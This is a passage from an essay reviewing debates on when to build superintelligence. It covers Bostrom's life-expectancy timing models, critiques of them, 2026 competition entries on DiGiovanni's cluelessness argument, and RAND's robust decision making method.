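Barnett's conclusion about delay depends on a forecast about an unprecedented technology, and he distrusts such forecasts when others make them about the long run. He may still be right, but by his own way of counting, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just one percentage point.

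### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom works through the same trade-off with explicit numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play is safe, while people will all die anyway without superintelligence.

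His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It has three inputs:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.
- With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, and someone who faced that rate for ever would live 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average.
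- The launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately.

Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The 97% figure shocked many readers. Bostrom told one of them that it doesn't mean such a risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below it. In the version on his website, he writes that it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong version he calls this only "plausible".

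### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so a model that lets the launch date vary is more useful. Suppose developers could launch at any time, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If they launch after t years, the average person's life expectancy is

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − risk at time t)

The first term counts the years people live while they wait for the launch. The second is the many years of life that follow a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving until then and the chance that the launch goes well.

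Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the chance of dying in that year. Write m₀ for yearly mortality before the launch (1/40), m₁ for mortality afterwards (1/1,400) and k for the rate at which the risk shrinks. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, k is about 0.105 and this threshold is 18.6%. Someone facing an initial risk of 20% should then wait about eight months, while someone facing 5% is already below the threshold and should launch at once.

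Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait at several starting levels of risk, assuming safety research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
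| People discount future years by 3% a year | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less the more you have | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the extra centuries of life come late and count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost fully. But if life after AI would be much better, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person wants that life sooner. The last row reflects how few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

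The best wait before launch is longest when safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. With a starting risk of 50% and only years of life counted, the best wait is 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year. If it removes 90% a year, the best wait is only 1.7 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes just 1% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

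Launching on these dates would still be very dangerous. In the version with all the complications, if the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by a tenth each year, the launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

### Fast development and a late pause

Bostrom's model separates the time it takes to develop the capability from any pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the capability exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then move slowly toward full deployment.

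In one scenario, the capability is five years away and the risk is now 20%. Safety research removes 10% of the risk a year until the capability arrives. It then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before slowing again. If nobody can change the date of arrival, the best pause lasts 3.6 months. If a decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan is to get the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

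Launching under the second plan carries a risk of about 10.5%, while keeping the original schedule means launching after 5.3 years at a risk of about 8.2%. The four extra years lower the risk by about two percentage points, but at the model's mortality rate, more than 9% of people would die during them. Given these assumptions, launching sooner is clearly better for people now alive.

But the rates of 70% and 25% are illustrative, and the plan also depends on the pause happening. Bostrom says that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. A developer that paused alone for 1.3 years would lose its lead long before the pause ended. If competition forced it to launch after about four months, the risk would still be about 14%, compared with 20% without a pause. One reader of the LessWrong version compared the strategy to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last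 possible second.

Bostrom thinks governments might help, for instance if the United States and China agreed to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. For these reasons, he says the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

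He also considers letting developers test the system during the pause. The official then picks a rule for launching based on the test results instead of a fixed date. If she starts out not knowing how risky the system is, tests lengthen the average pause in the five-year scenario from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, good results allow an earlier launch. Being able to respond to test results is an advantage over any fixed delay, provided developers would hold back after a bad result.

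### Old and young

An average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict over when to launch between people with few years left and people with many. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, then according to the formula for the best launch date, a person with ten years left should want to launch after about four months, when the risk is still 48%. A person with sixty years left should want to wait nearly thirteen years, until the risk is 13%.

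Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are worse off favours an earlier date, because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. One might object that the old have already had their share of life and that years beyond seventy or so add little, which would give the young the stronger claim and move the best date later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive now because they usually bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

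### Whose risk it is to take

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, which a surgeon would normally seek from a patient. He thinks developers should have the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He suspects that an ordinary person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a thousand-year life, would rudely dismiss the question rather than answer 95% or even 1%.

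A commenter on LessWrong raised a similar objection, and Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the options. One can work out how different dates would affect people without taking a view on who should choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't help an official who has done it and finds that most people would refuse the operation. People also can't opt out, since those who refuse would face the same danger as those who agree.

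Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the conclusions, since he can always attribute them to the person-affecting view. Bostrom told the commenter that he doesn't endorse that view all things considered, but regards it as one part of a more plausible position and worth examining separately. When the commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as an argument for speed, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

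### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom deliberately excludes what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also leaves out the impersonal analysis, which would count possible future generations, and says it might never be written. But he says that anyone who wants to know the best date all things considered would have to take such factors into account.

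One critic on LessWrong compared ignoring future people to the outlook of a sociopath. If earlier generations had reasoned this way, the critic argued, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. The critic agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Almost any politician, the critic argued, would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if people otherwise lived happily.

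The critic has the stronger argument, because a little concern for future generations changes the result a great deal. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% starting risk, and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the optimal wait rose from eight months to eleven years, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6.3%. People could still expect to live around a thousand years. Life expectancy changes slowly near the launch date that maximizes it, so people now alive can gain a lot of safety by giving up a small share of their expected years.

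The same commenter pointed out that the basic model doesn't distinguish between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Most of us would call the second option monstrous, yet it is the better one if we care about the future, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that actively killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even when the expected number of deaths is the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

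### The promised cures

Raising the 1,400-year figure would shorten the wait only slightly, but lowering it a lot would make the wait much longer. If a successful launch gave people a million years, the eight-month wait would shrink to about five months. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the same formula would give a wait of nearly eleven years.

If medicine took twenty years to transform after the launch, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall only from 97% to about 95%. Unequal access to treatment could lower it more. A commenter on the LessWrong version asked why we should assume that everyone gets the treatment, and suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might. That would raise average life expectancy by about four and a half hours. The break-even risk would be 77% if one survivor in ten got the long life, and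 25% if one in a hundred did. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals may benefit more than others, but he treats most questions about who gains as outside the paper's scope.

Other readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, since whoever controls a superintelligence could enslave everyone else and keep them alive. In the model, failure has a value of zero. If failure instead meant a life as bad as the 1,400-year life is good, the break-even risk would fall to 49%.

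A medical breakthrough might also extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would justify a much longer wait. One commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he admits how much depends on it. In reply to a related comment, he said that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this possibility as another reason to pause as late as possible.

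### A direction for some officials

Considering only people now alive removes the quantity that was hardest to estimate, the value of a future run by AI, but not the disagreement about risk. The table compares a launch in five years with a launch today, using Bostrom's simplest timing model, which assumes 1,400-year lives.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
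|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −149 years | −115 years | −47 years |
| 10% | −126 years | −26 years | +175 years |
| 50% | −92 years | +112 years | +521 years |

*Change in the average person's life expectancy from waiting five years.*

An official who is confident that the risk is 5% or lower should reject the delay, because it does harm at every rate in the table. If she thinks the risk is around 50%, she should wait unless safety research is nearly useless. If her range runs from 5% to 50%, or if she says 20% and has no idea how fast research will go, the delay helps under some of her estimates and does harm under others. Under the maximality rule, she then can't rank the two dates even if she counts only people now alive.

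Changing the medical assumption can also reverse the answer. At a risk of 20%, with research removing 10% a year, the average person loses 26 expected years of life from the delay. If successful AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the average person would gain more than three years from the delay.

Barnett and Bostrom both start from the interests of people now alive, but they disagree about what a pause can achieve. Barnett believes that AI becomes safer mainly through widespread use. Bostrom expects researchers to make rapid safety progress once they have a finished system but before its full deployment, and his case for a late pause depends mostly on that progress. Researchers could begin to test this disagreement by comparing the number of serious faults they find in a new model before its release with the number discovered only afterwards.

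## Summer 2026: critiques of the unawareness argument

An official needs to fall back on the interests of people now alive only if impartial value fails to rank earlier and later AI. In summer 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition for critics of DiGiovanni's argument that it does fail. The organisers, Tremlett and Aldred, offered $7,000 in prizes, plus up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive critique (*Announcing*, 2026). The competition drew 76 entries, but the judges (Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself) did not award the larger prize and said their minds had not significantly changed.

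### Ruling out options that are never best

The winning essay was Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). He argues, against DiGiovanni, that people can justifiably prefer some options to others without giving up imprecise probabilities.

In Thornley's main example, your probabilities for some claim range from below 1% to above 99%. You have three options: bet on the claim and save 100 lives if it is true, bet against it and save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for sure. Betting on the claim saves less than one life in expectation if its probability is below 1%, and betting against it saves less than one if its probability is above 99%. Since neither bet is better than the sure life across the whole range, DiGiovanni's standard gives you no justification for preferring either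 bet to the sure life. Thornley thinks it would still be wrong to choose the sure life, because at every probability in the range at least one of the bets saves 50 or more lives in expectation.

Even someone who doesn't share that intuition could toss a coin and bet that the claim is true if it lands heads and false if it lands tails. This saves 50 lives in expectation, however likely the claim is. Under every probability assignment, that is better than saving one life for certain, so it is the better option even by the maximality rule.

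The official can use the same reasoning. Suppose someone offers her a half-measure, perhaps a delay so badly enforced that it has most of the drawbacks and few of the benefits.

| Option | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 | Estimate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1.1 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| No delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-measure | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.9 |
| Coin toss between delay and no delay | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.65 |

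Neither delay nor no delay beats the half-measure on all three estimates, but the coin toss does. She therefore has an impartial reason not to choose the half-measure. Thornley uses the toss to show that something better than the half-measure is available. He isn't recommending that governments toss coins, since a toss can never be better than both of the options it mixes.

More generally, if an option isn't best under any assignment in the set, some lottery over the other options beats it under all of them. If an option is uniquely best under at least one assignment, nothing beats it under all of them. Thornley advises avoiding the never-best options and choosing one that is uniquely best under some assignment.

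Mathematically, the set must include every weighted average of its members, so an official can't dismiss a compromise just because it isn't best on any of her three estimates. For example, a well-designed short delay might be worth 0.6, −0.05 and −0.1 on those estimates. It isn't best on any of them, but no mixture of the full delay and no delay beats it on all three. If she splits her credence evenly between Estimates 1 and 3, she should choose the short delay, because it averages 0.25, while the full delay averages −0.1.

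Thornley spots never-best options in practice by comparing an option with its close variants. He doubts that reflecting on your present evidence could ever convince you that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than both giving $4.99 and giving $5.01. Buhler objected that this would rule out giving any amount to any charity. Thornley answered that it doesn't rule out extreme choices, such as giving away everything you have, though he conceded that someone could vary the timing of even that by a millisecond. Another commenter objected that the test overlooks ties. If a cent makes no difference, the three donations are equally good, and an option that ties for best hasn't been beaten.

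The test does little to narrow the choice of date in Bostrom's simplest timing model. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the starting risk could be anything from 20% to 50%, every wait from eight months to 9.4 years is best for some starting risk, so the official can't exclude any of them. She can exclude shorter and longer waits, but the ordinary maximality rule already excludes those without a coin.

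Clifton liked the argument but thought that being uniquely best under one assignment was very weak support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one assignment and terrible under another, where the best choice is to leave and campaign for a pause. He wouldn't let such weak support override common-sense morality. Thornley replied that his rule covers only impartial consequences, and that someone who also gives weight to other moral views can still choose, overall, an option that isn't best under any assignment.

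The official's more basic objection is that Thornley's test rules out certain half-measures but doesn't settle whether to delay. Delay is best on Estimate 1 and no delay is best on the other two, so both pass. When several options pass, Thornley would choose using the probabilities he would give if forced to name a number, as people who trust their best guesses already do.

Clifton also disliked the appeal to randomising. Once the coin has landed on delay, the official has a policy worth 1.1, −0.3 and −1.3, which she no longer prefers to the half-measure. This is the sealed-envelope problem again. Thornley pointed out an even stranger case. Suppose project A is worth 1,000 if some claim is true and −900 if it is false, project B has these values reversed, and project C loses 1 either way. A lottery with a 5% chance of A, a 5% chance of B and a 90% chance of C is worth 4.1 whether or not the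 claim is true. You should therefore prefer the lottery to doing nothing, even though it will very probably give you C, which is certainly worse than doing nothing.

That is hard to accept, but anyone who rejects it must also reject a principle of DiGiovanni's own framework, that higher expected value under every assignment justifies a preference.

### Degrees instead of yes or no

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) shared second place with the defence of bottom-up bracketing. Vinding keeps the set of probability assignments but argues against the maximality rule.

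In one thought experiment, a group of beings faces a lifetime of torture. You can do nothing, or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Because one end of the range is slightly below zero, the maximality rule doesn't rank the two options and permits you to do nothing. If a tiny piece of evidence then moves that end slightly above zero, the rule requires you to act. Lewis had already complained that one member of the set can block a comparison. Vinding adds that it makes no sense for such weak evidence to decide the matter when much stronger evidence had made no difference.

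He also sees a problem with everyday choices. If unlikely possibilities count, such as the world being a computer simulation, there may be no unanimous case even for ordinary precautions against injury. If they don't count, the rule may support a precaution judged by its effects over the next hour or year, but at some point extending that period slightly will make the support vanish all at once.

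Vinding would let one option be better than another *to a degree*. For an option compared with doing nothing, whose expected values range from below zero to above it, one simple measure is

degree = midpoint of the range ÷ half its width

The result lies between −1 and 1. The official's estimates of delay run from −1.3 to 1.1, so the midpoint is −0.1 and half the width is 1.2. Dividing the first by the second gives a degree of about −0.08, a slight lean against delay. The cheaper method of delay shifts the range to run from −1.2 to 1.2, which removes the lean. Saving another 0.1 would produce an equal lean in favour. Small benefits therefore make a difference, whereas they usually don't under the maximality rule.

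But they may make very little difference. If a policy has long-run effects anywhere from −h to h and adds a known benefit d, it is better to degree d ÷ h. In the official's example, five years of civilisation are worth 0.0005, so with h at 1.2, gaining them would make a policy better to degree of about 0.0004.

Vinding offers this measure only as an illustration and expects that better ones exist. He defends the midpoint because it favours neither optimists nor pessimists and can't be too far off whichever end is right. But the midpoint depends entirely on the two most extreme estimates. If the official's middle estimate rose from −0.3 to +1.0, the degree would still be −0.08. If she added one new estimate of −3, it would fall to −0.46. Vinding believes that some assignments are more plausible than others, and the extremes are presumably the least plausible, so it is odd for the measure to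 depend only on them. Weighting the estimates by plausibility would avoid this, but the official would then be taking an average again.

Clifton raised a different difficulty. To compare two options that both have uncertain values, Vinding subtracts one midpoint from the other and divides by the sum of the half-widths. The answer can then depend on things that neither option affects. The worst-case rule had the same flaw when one of the official's estimates came from a pessimist about p, the chance of takeover without delay. Using the same total values as before gives:

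| | Midpoint, no delay | Midpoint, delay | Degree to which delay is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% throughout | 95.5 | 94.7 | −0.11 |
| p = 50% in Estimate 1 | 79.5 | 79.9 | +0.01 |

Delay has the same effects in both rows, yet the lean changes direction. Vinding answers that she is comparing her expectations about total outcomes, so the background may be relevant. Vinding adds that anyone who dislikes this should compare it with what the maximality rule implies about torture.

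She could instead apply the measure to the difference between the two policies, which gives −0.08 in both rows. Clifton would explore that approach, but he notes that such a rule can rank policies in a cycle. Suppose no delay is worth 0 on each of three estimates, a short delay is worth −2, 3 and −2, and a long delay is worth 1, 1 and −4. The short delay then beats no delay, the long delay beats the short one, and no delay beats the long one.

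DiGiovanni has some sympathy for the attack on the maximality rule, but he worries that the ends of the range are themselves hopelessly vague. When he compares the total consequences of two actions, he sees no reason to think the good end is either further from zero than the bad end or nearer. The official's degree of −0.08 is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. If her upper figure could be anything from 0.9 to 1.3, and her lower figure anything from −1.5 to −1.1, the degree could be anywhere from −0.25 to about +0.08, and she can't tell which way she leans.

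Vinding accepts that fuzziness can make the answer unclear when the degree is close to zero, but he thinks it matters much less when a range is lopsided. An option worth between −1 and 100 is better than nothing to a degree of about 0.98, and moving the ends a little hardly changes that. This is a good reply for lopsided ranges, but the official's range isn't lopsided.

Vinding believes that research to improve our estimates, and saving money and training people for later use, have lopsided ranges, because the arguments for them are stronger than the arguments against. He adds that comparing the strategy that looks best with the one that looks worst should be even easier, since the expected difference grows while the fuzziness may not. DiGiovanni answers that these strategies could also have large side effects on lock-in, which nobody understands well enough to say whether they would help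 or harm. Vinding doesn't see why large, uncertain side effects should prevent a comparison rather than just weaken it. At this point they disagree about how vague the evidence is, which a formula can't settle.

### Hard questions and hopeless ones

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay that appeared too late for the competition, argues that believers in cluelessness confuse failing to answer a hard question with being clueless about it. Its author takes cluelessness to mean that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgment, however carefully they investigate, and he thinks it is far too early to say that. He often has no idea what to conclude about a difficult question, but he expects that other people could reach a reasonable view, and that he might too after more work.

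In a comment quoted in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story that Buhler entered in the competition, DiGiovanni finds it plausible that people with much more evidence and better models of the cosmos could compare some actions. But the official has to choose now, so it is little comfort to her that the question may be hard rather than unanswerable.

The fallibilist essay does better on arbitrariness. Its author sees the appeal of thinking that any exact credence would be arbitrary, but says this is a worry about *how to find* the right credence. One credence could still be best supported by the evidence even if nobody has a method for finding it, just as some philosophical claims are true although no method reliably identifies them. If he is right, one set of weights on the official's three estimates is correct, but she would still have trouble telling whether it gives −0.17 or +0.34.

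He is also less confident that DiGiovanni's premises are all true than that starting a nuclear war would be worse in expectation. A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard", who knows everything the author knows but thinks nuclear war would be good on balance, because the survivors might build a more peaceful civilisation or kinder aliens might inherit the galaxy. The commenter asked why we should trust one over the other. The author replied that the same question applies to someone who expects the future *not* to resemble the past, and that at some point people have to judge which claim is more credible.

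The commenter answered that evolution has tested some judgments and not others. People who thought it was safe to jump off cliffs died, so we have a reason to trust our judgment about cliffs. Nothing similar has weeded out mistaken views about the next billion years. I think the commenter is right that the two kinds of judgment have different support, although I still find it hard to believe that Anti-Richard's guess is as good as anyone else's.

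The author proposes breaking such ties with the principle that what looks good in the short run is more likely to be good than bad in the long run, though with many exceptions. Saving lives and giving people more control over their own lives probably helps later generations more often than it harms them. The commenter treats this principle as one of many considerations, and notes that a growing human population has also meant vast numbers of farmed animals. The principle would extend any near-term verdict about AI's timing to the long run, so its usefulness depends on that verdict. It would not help an official who can't tell whether delay is good for people alive today.

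### Acting on a best guess

Michael Dickens defends best guesses more directly in *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess*, which the forum published the same week. He sets imprecise probabilities aside and argues that people should act as if they had precise ones, even if they rarely write those probabilities down.

Dickens begins with the example of trusting a sandwich. DiGiovanni explains this trust, like our trust in a painkiller, by known mechanisms and past success. Dickens objects that unawareness concerns whatever our understanding leaves out, so we can't know that we are less unaware about sandwiches than about the far future. He thinks we trust our judgment about sandwiches without being able to justify that trust, and that we may do the same for the next million years.

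DiGiovanni again answers that the difference is only one of degree, but large enough to prevent a ranking. Someone who doubts this has to argue that even these rough comparisons of imprecision are arbitrary. Dickens suggests they are, but it would be strange to have no idea whether we understand sandwiches better than galactic civilisations.

Dickens also argues that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it. In another example, a selfish person stranded in the desert promises $100 to a selfish driver for a ride to town, and the driver can tell when people are lying. Most formal decision theories advise the person not to pay once in town, so the driver refuses to take them. Ordinary people see that they should make the promise and keep it. DiGiovanni accepts that a judgment can be sound without a formal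 justification. He calls a comparison arbitrary when, on balance, we have no more justification for it than for the opposite one. Mathematicians can also sometimes check their intuitions against proofs.

Perhaps theorists will eventually explain how to reason about possibilities nobody has conceived of. Dickens imagines a large grid in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells change by fixed rules. Horizontal spaceships (a type of moving pattern) count as good and vertical ones as bad. You can see only a small square of the grid, and the rest is random. He expects someone could prove that seeing the square lets you predict better than chance whether the whole grid is good on balance. That seems likely, but only because a random remainder favours neither direction. DiGiovanni denies that the unseen part of our own future is balanced in that way.

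Their main disagreement may be over whether unknown effects cancel out in expectation, as Dickens thinks they do. DiGiovanni's test case is the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. If you have no idea whether a pause would lower existential risk, and the number of signatures then grows from 34,000 to 40,000, you gain slight evidence for the pause, but he thinks you still have no idea whether it would lower the risk. Dickens says he would have learned something if the number grew faster than expected.

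Both can be right about that. If your credence that a pause helps runs from 0.30 to 0.70, and the new signatures raise the odds by 5%, the range becomes 0.31 to 0.71. You have learned something but still can't say whether a pause is more likely to help than to harm. Dickens can, because he began with a single credence. He says he can't imagine having a range instead, because if the evidence favours neither side, he must find the two equally plausible.

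Dickens offers his own example, in which Alice has two hidden piles of objects and he has no idea which is heavier. She takes an object from the left pile and shows him a pebble. He infers that the left pile is probably still heavier, because an object drawn at random is more likely to come from the larger pile. A commenter pointed out that this gives him strong new evidence, which outweighs the old. A fairer test would be a breeze that blows a little dust from one pile to the other. If Dickens would bet based on the dust, he must already have assumed the point in dispute, that the earlier considerations were exactly balanced.

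### How coarse is too coarse?

DiGiovanni doesn't say exactly how coarse our understanding must be before options become incomparable, and Buhler thinks this may be the most promising place to challenge him.

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, passengers try to get off a train just before it enters a country where people's views about the total good are no better justified than the opposite views. Each station is a decision. At the first, you can refuse to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity. (The story assumes that extinction would be bad, but readers who doubt this can substitute another outcome.) At the next, you can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity. Later stations replace the AI with bioengineers, then the leaders of all the nuclear states, then a single president. The first realistic decision comes near the end, where you can try to persuade the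 American government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

Each station adds a reason for doubt. Stopping an attack could raise the risk of extinction later, because a failed attack might teach humanity to protect itself, as small forest fires can prevent larger ones. This possibility hardly matters if the attacker would almost certainly succeed, but matters more as the attacker gets weaker. Warning a government about nuclear war might also make it more suspicious of its rivals. Tony, an experienced passenger, gets off well before the first realistic station and admits that she isn't sure where the border is.

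One reader objected that the first station is too easy because the button's description already includes its consequences. If the button were only labeled as causing extinction, the reader argued, the doubts would return. Buhler pointed to the second station, where the AI might fail but most people would still want to stop it.

The official can draw a similar line for delay. Let the loss from delay be 0.5 as before, and suppose she is sure that a future run by AI is worth between 20% and 90% as much as one run by people. A delay certain to cut the chance of takeover by ten percentage points is then worth between +0.5 and +7.5, so she should choose it. At five points the lower figure is zero, and below five she has no ranking. If the AI-run future might be as good as the human one, she has no ranking however much the delay cuts the risk. Nobody can give her exact ranges, so she cannot draw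 the line exactly.

A blurred border doesn't refute DiGiovanni's claim, since some men are clearly bald even though nobody knows how many hairs separate them from men who aren't. But the blur does make the claim harder to support, because it fails if even one realistic pair of actions doesn't lie beyond the border. DiGiovanni told Vinding that the claim could fail for some particular pair, but that he thought anyone who says it does faces quite a high burden of proof. Buhler doesn't name such a pair either.

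### Simulated agents

Another entry, dan.pandori's *The Learning Trap* (2026), tried to measure the losses from cluelessness by comparing artificial agents in three simple models. According to the authorship note, the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the entire essay and designed the simulations. dan.pandori chose this line of criticism from several the model had suggested, directed the work, reproduced the results and endorsed the argument. The competition allowed AI use, although the organisers' note to *Selected Cluelessness Critique Competition Entries* said they would leave out some AI-generated pieces because they were unreadable.

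In the first model, an agent chooses 500 times between doing nothing, which is worth zero, and ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. Each time it tries a project, it gets a noisy reading of that project's value. The essay compares four agents over 300 runs:

- A precise agent has one probability distribution for each project. It draws a possible value for each from its current beliefs and acts if the best draw is above zero.
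- A "defaulter" has a wide set of distributions and tries a project only if even the most pessimistic one gives it a positive expected value.
- A "free-picker" has the same set but chooses at random among all the options that nothing else beats, including doing nothing.
- A fourth agent picks projects at random throughout.

The precise agent earned about 661 on average and the free-picker about 670, a difference too small to be meaningful. The random agent ended near zero, and the defaulter earned exactly zero because it never acted. The free-picker started with eleven options it couldn't rank, had fewer than two on average after 100 steps, and finished with one. The essay concludes that an agent loses almost nothing by finding options incomparable, but loses a great deal if it does nothing whenever they are.

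The defaulter's result follows from its design and could have been predicted without the 300 runs. Its set includes distributions on which every project is harmful, so it can't act until it has evidence, and it gets evidence only by acting. The free-picker did well because each reading was evidence about a project's whole value. DiGiovanni says that people never get such readings for total consequences.

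The second model removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions with opposite values and never learns the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess earned an average of 0.001, the same as tossing a coin and well within the margin of error around zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about decisions like this one. But this result also follows from the model's design, because the agent's guess is unrelated to the truth. Dickens or Lewis would say that people's guesses usually have some connection to it.

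The third model matters most for AI. A familiar activity is worth 1 per step, while an unfamiliar one is either worth 2 per step or does 50 units of damage on first contact. Trying it once reveals which, and the agent can then stay or go back. Exploring gains roughly one unit per remaining step if things go well and loses about 50 if they don't. It is therefore worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 50 ÷ (50 + T), where T is the number of steps:

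| Steps | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 84% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 34% |
| 250 | 17% |
| 500 | 9% |

An agent that puts its probability of success anywhere from 15% to 90% can't rank the two policies over 100 steps. Over 500 steps, exploring is better at every probability in that range, so the agent should explore under the maximality rule, even without a best guess.

DiGiovanni made three replies. He said he had never claimed that people should default to doing nothing, because they can still act on reasons other than impartial ones. He objected that the third model treats learning something new as if it were learning everything that determines whether an action is good, which would take far longer. He also argued that nobody knows how much time there is. If T could be anything from 10 to 500, the agent above can't rank the policies.

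Its assumption that damage is limited causes even more trouble for AI policy. The agent loses 50 units if exploration fails and can then return to the familiar activity, but an AI takeover might make recovery impossible. If failure destroyed everything the familiar activity would have produced, exploring would gain or lose about T, so it would need a 50% chance of success however long the horizon. The agent with a range of 15% to 90% could then never tell whether to explore, because that range includes 50%.

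dan.pandori accepted that DiGiovanni doesn't strongly favour inaction, and put the rest of the dispute down to different views about how clueless people are and how quickly they can learn. If bad short-term forecasts would count as evidence for cluelessness, dan.pandori argued, good ones should count against it. The reply ended by asking what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would convince him that people can know the long-term consequences of what they do. DiGiovanni's comment to Buhler mentions much more evidence and better models of the cosmos, but not any particular discovery that would be enough.

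## 2003 to 2026: policy methods that do without agreed probabilities

An official has to act before the evidence that might settle the question arrives. Planners of flood walls, armies and power grids face a milder version of this problem, and some have developed ways to choose a policy when nobody can agree on the probabilities. One of the best known is robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at the American research organisation RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

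Lempert and colleagues designed their method for deep uncertainty, in which analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possibilities are or how to value the outcomes. They ask which actions today would serve people's long-term interests in many different futures, instead of trying to predict what the future will bring. AI's timing involves all three kinds of uncertainty.

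In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, and another expected a three-hour working day. Nobody could tell which forecasts to believe, so a planner would have done better to test policies against all of them than to pick one.

### How robust decision making works

Slightly simplified, the method runs like this:

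1. List the available policies, the uncertain factors outside anyone's control, the ways in which these might interact, and the standards by which different people would judge the results.
2. Build a computer model that turns any combination of these into a scenario, and run it hundreds or even millions of times.
3. Look for a policy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in most scenarios and by most of the standards.
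4. Search for scenarios in which that policy fails, and find out what they have in common.
5. Revise the policy to deal with them, and search again.
6. When revision stops helping, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

The policies that survive are usually adaptive. Planners choose a first step, name the signals they will watch, and decide in advance how they would change course in response.

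Lempert and colleagues tried this by asking which policies for the next ten years would allow both economic growth and a healthy environment in the 21st century. No fixed policy did well in every future, so they tested a target: rich and poor countries would stop emissions from growing faster than their economies after 2010. The target looked good until a computer search for failures found futures in which enforcing it destroyed poor countries' growth, because cutting pollution there cost about ten times what it had in the past.

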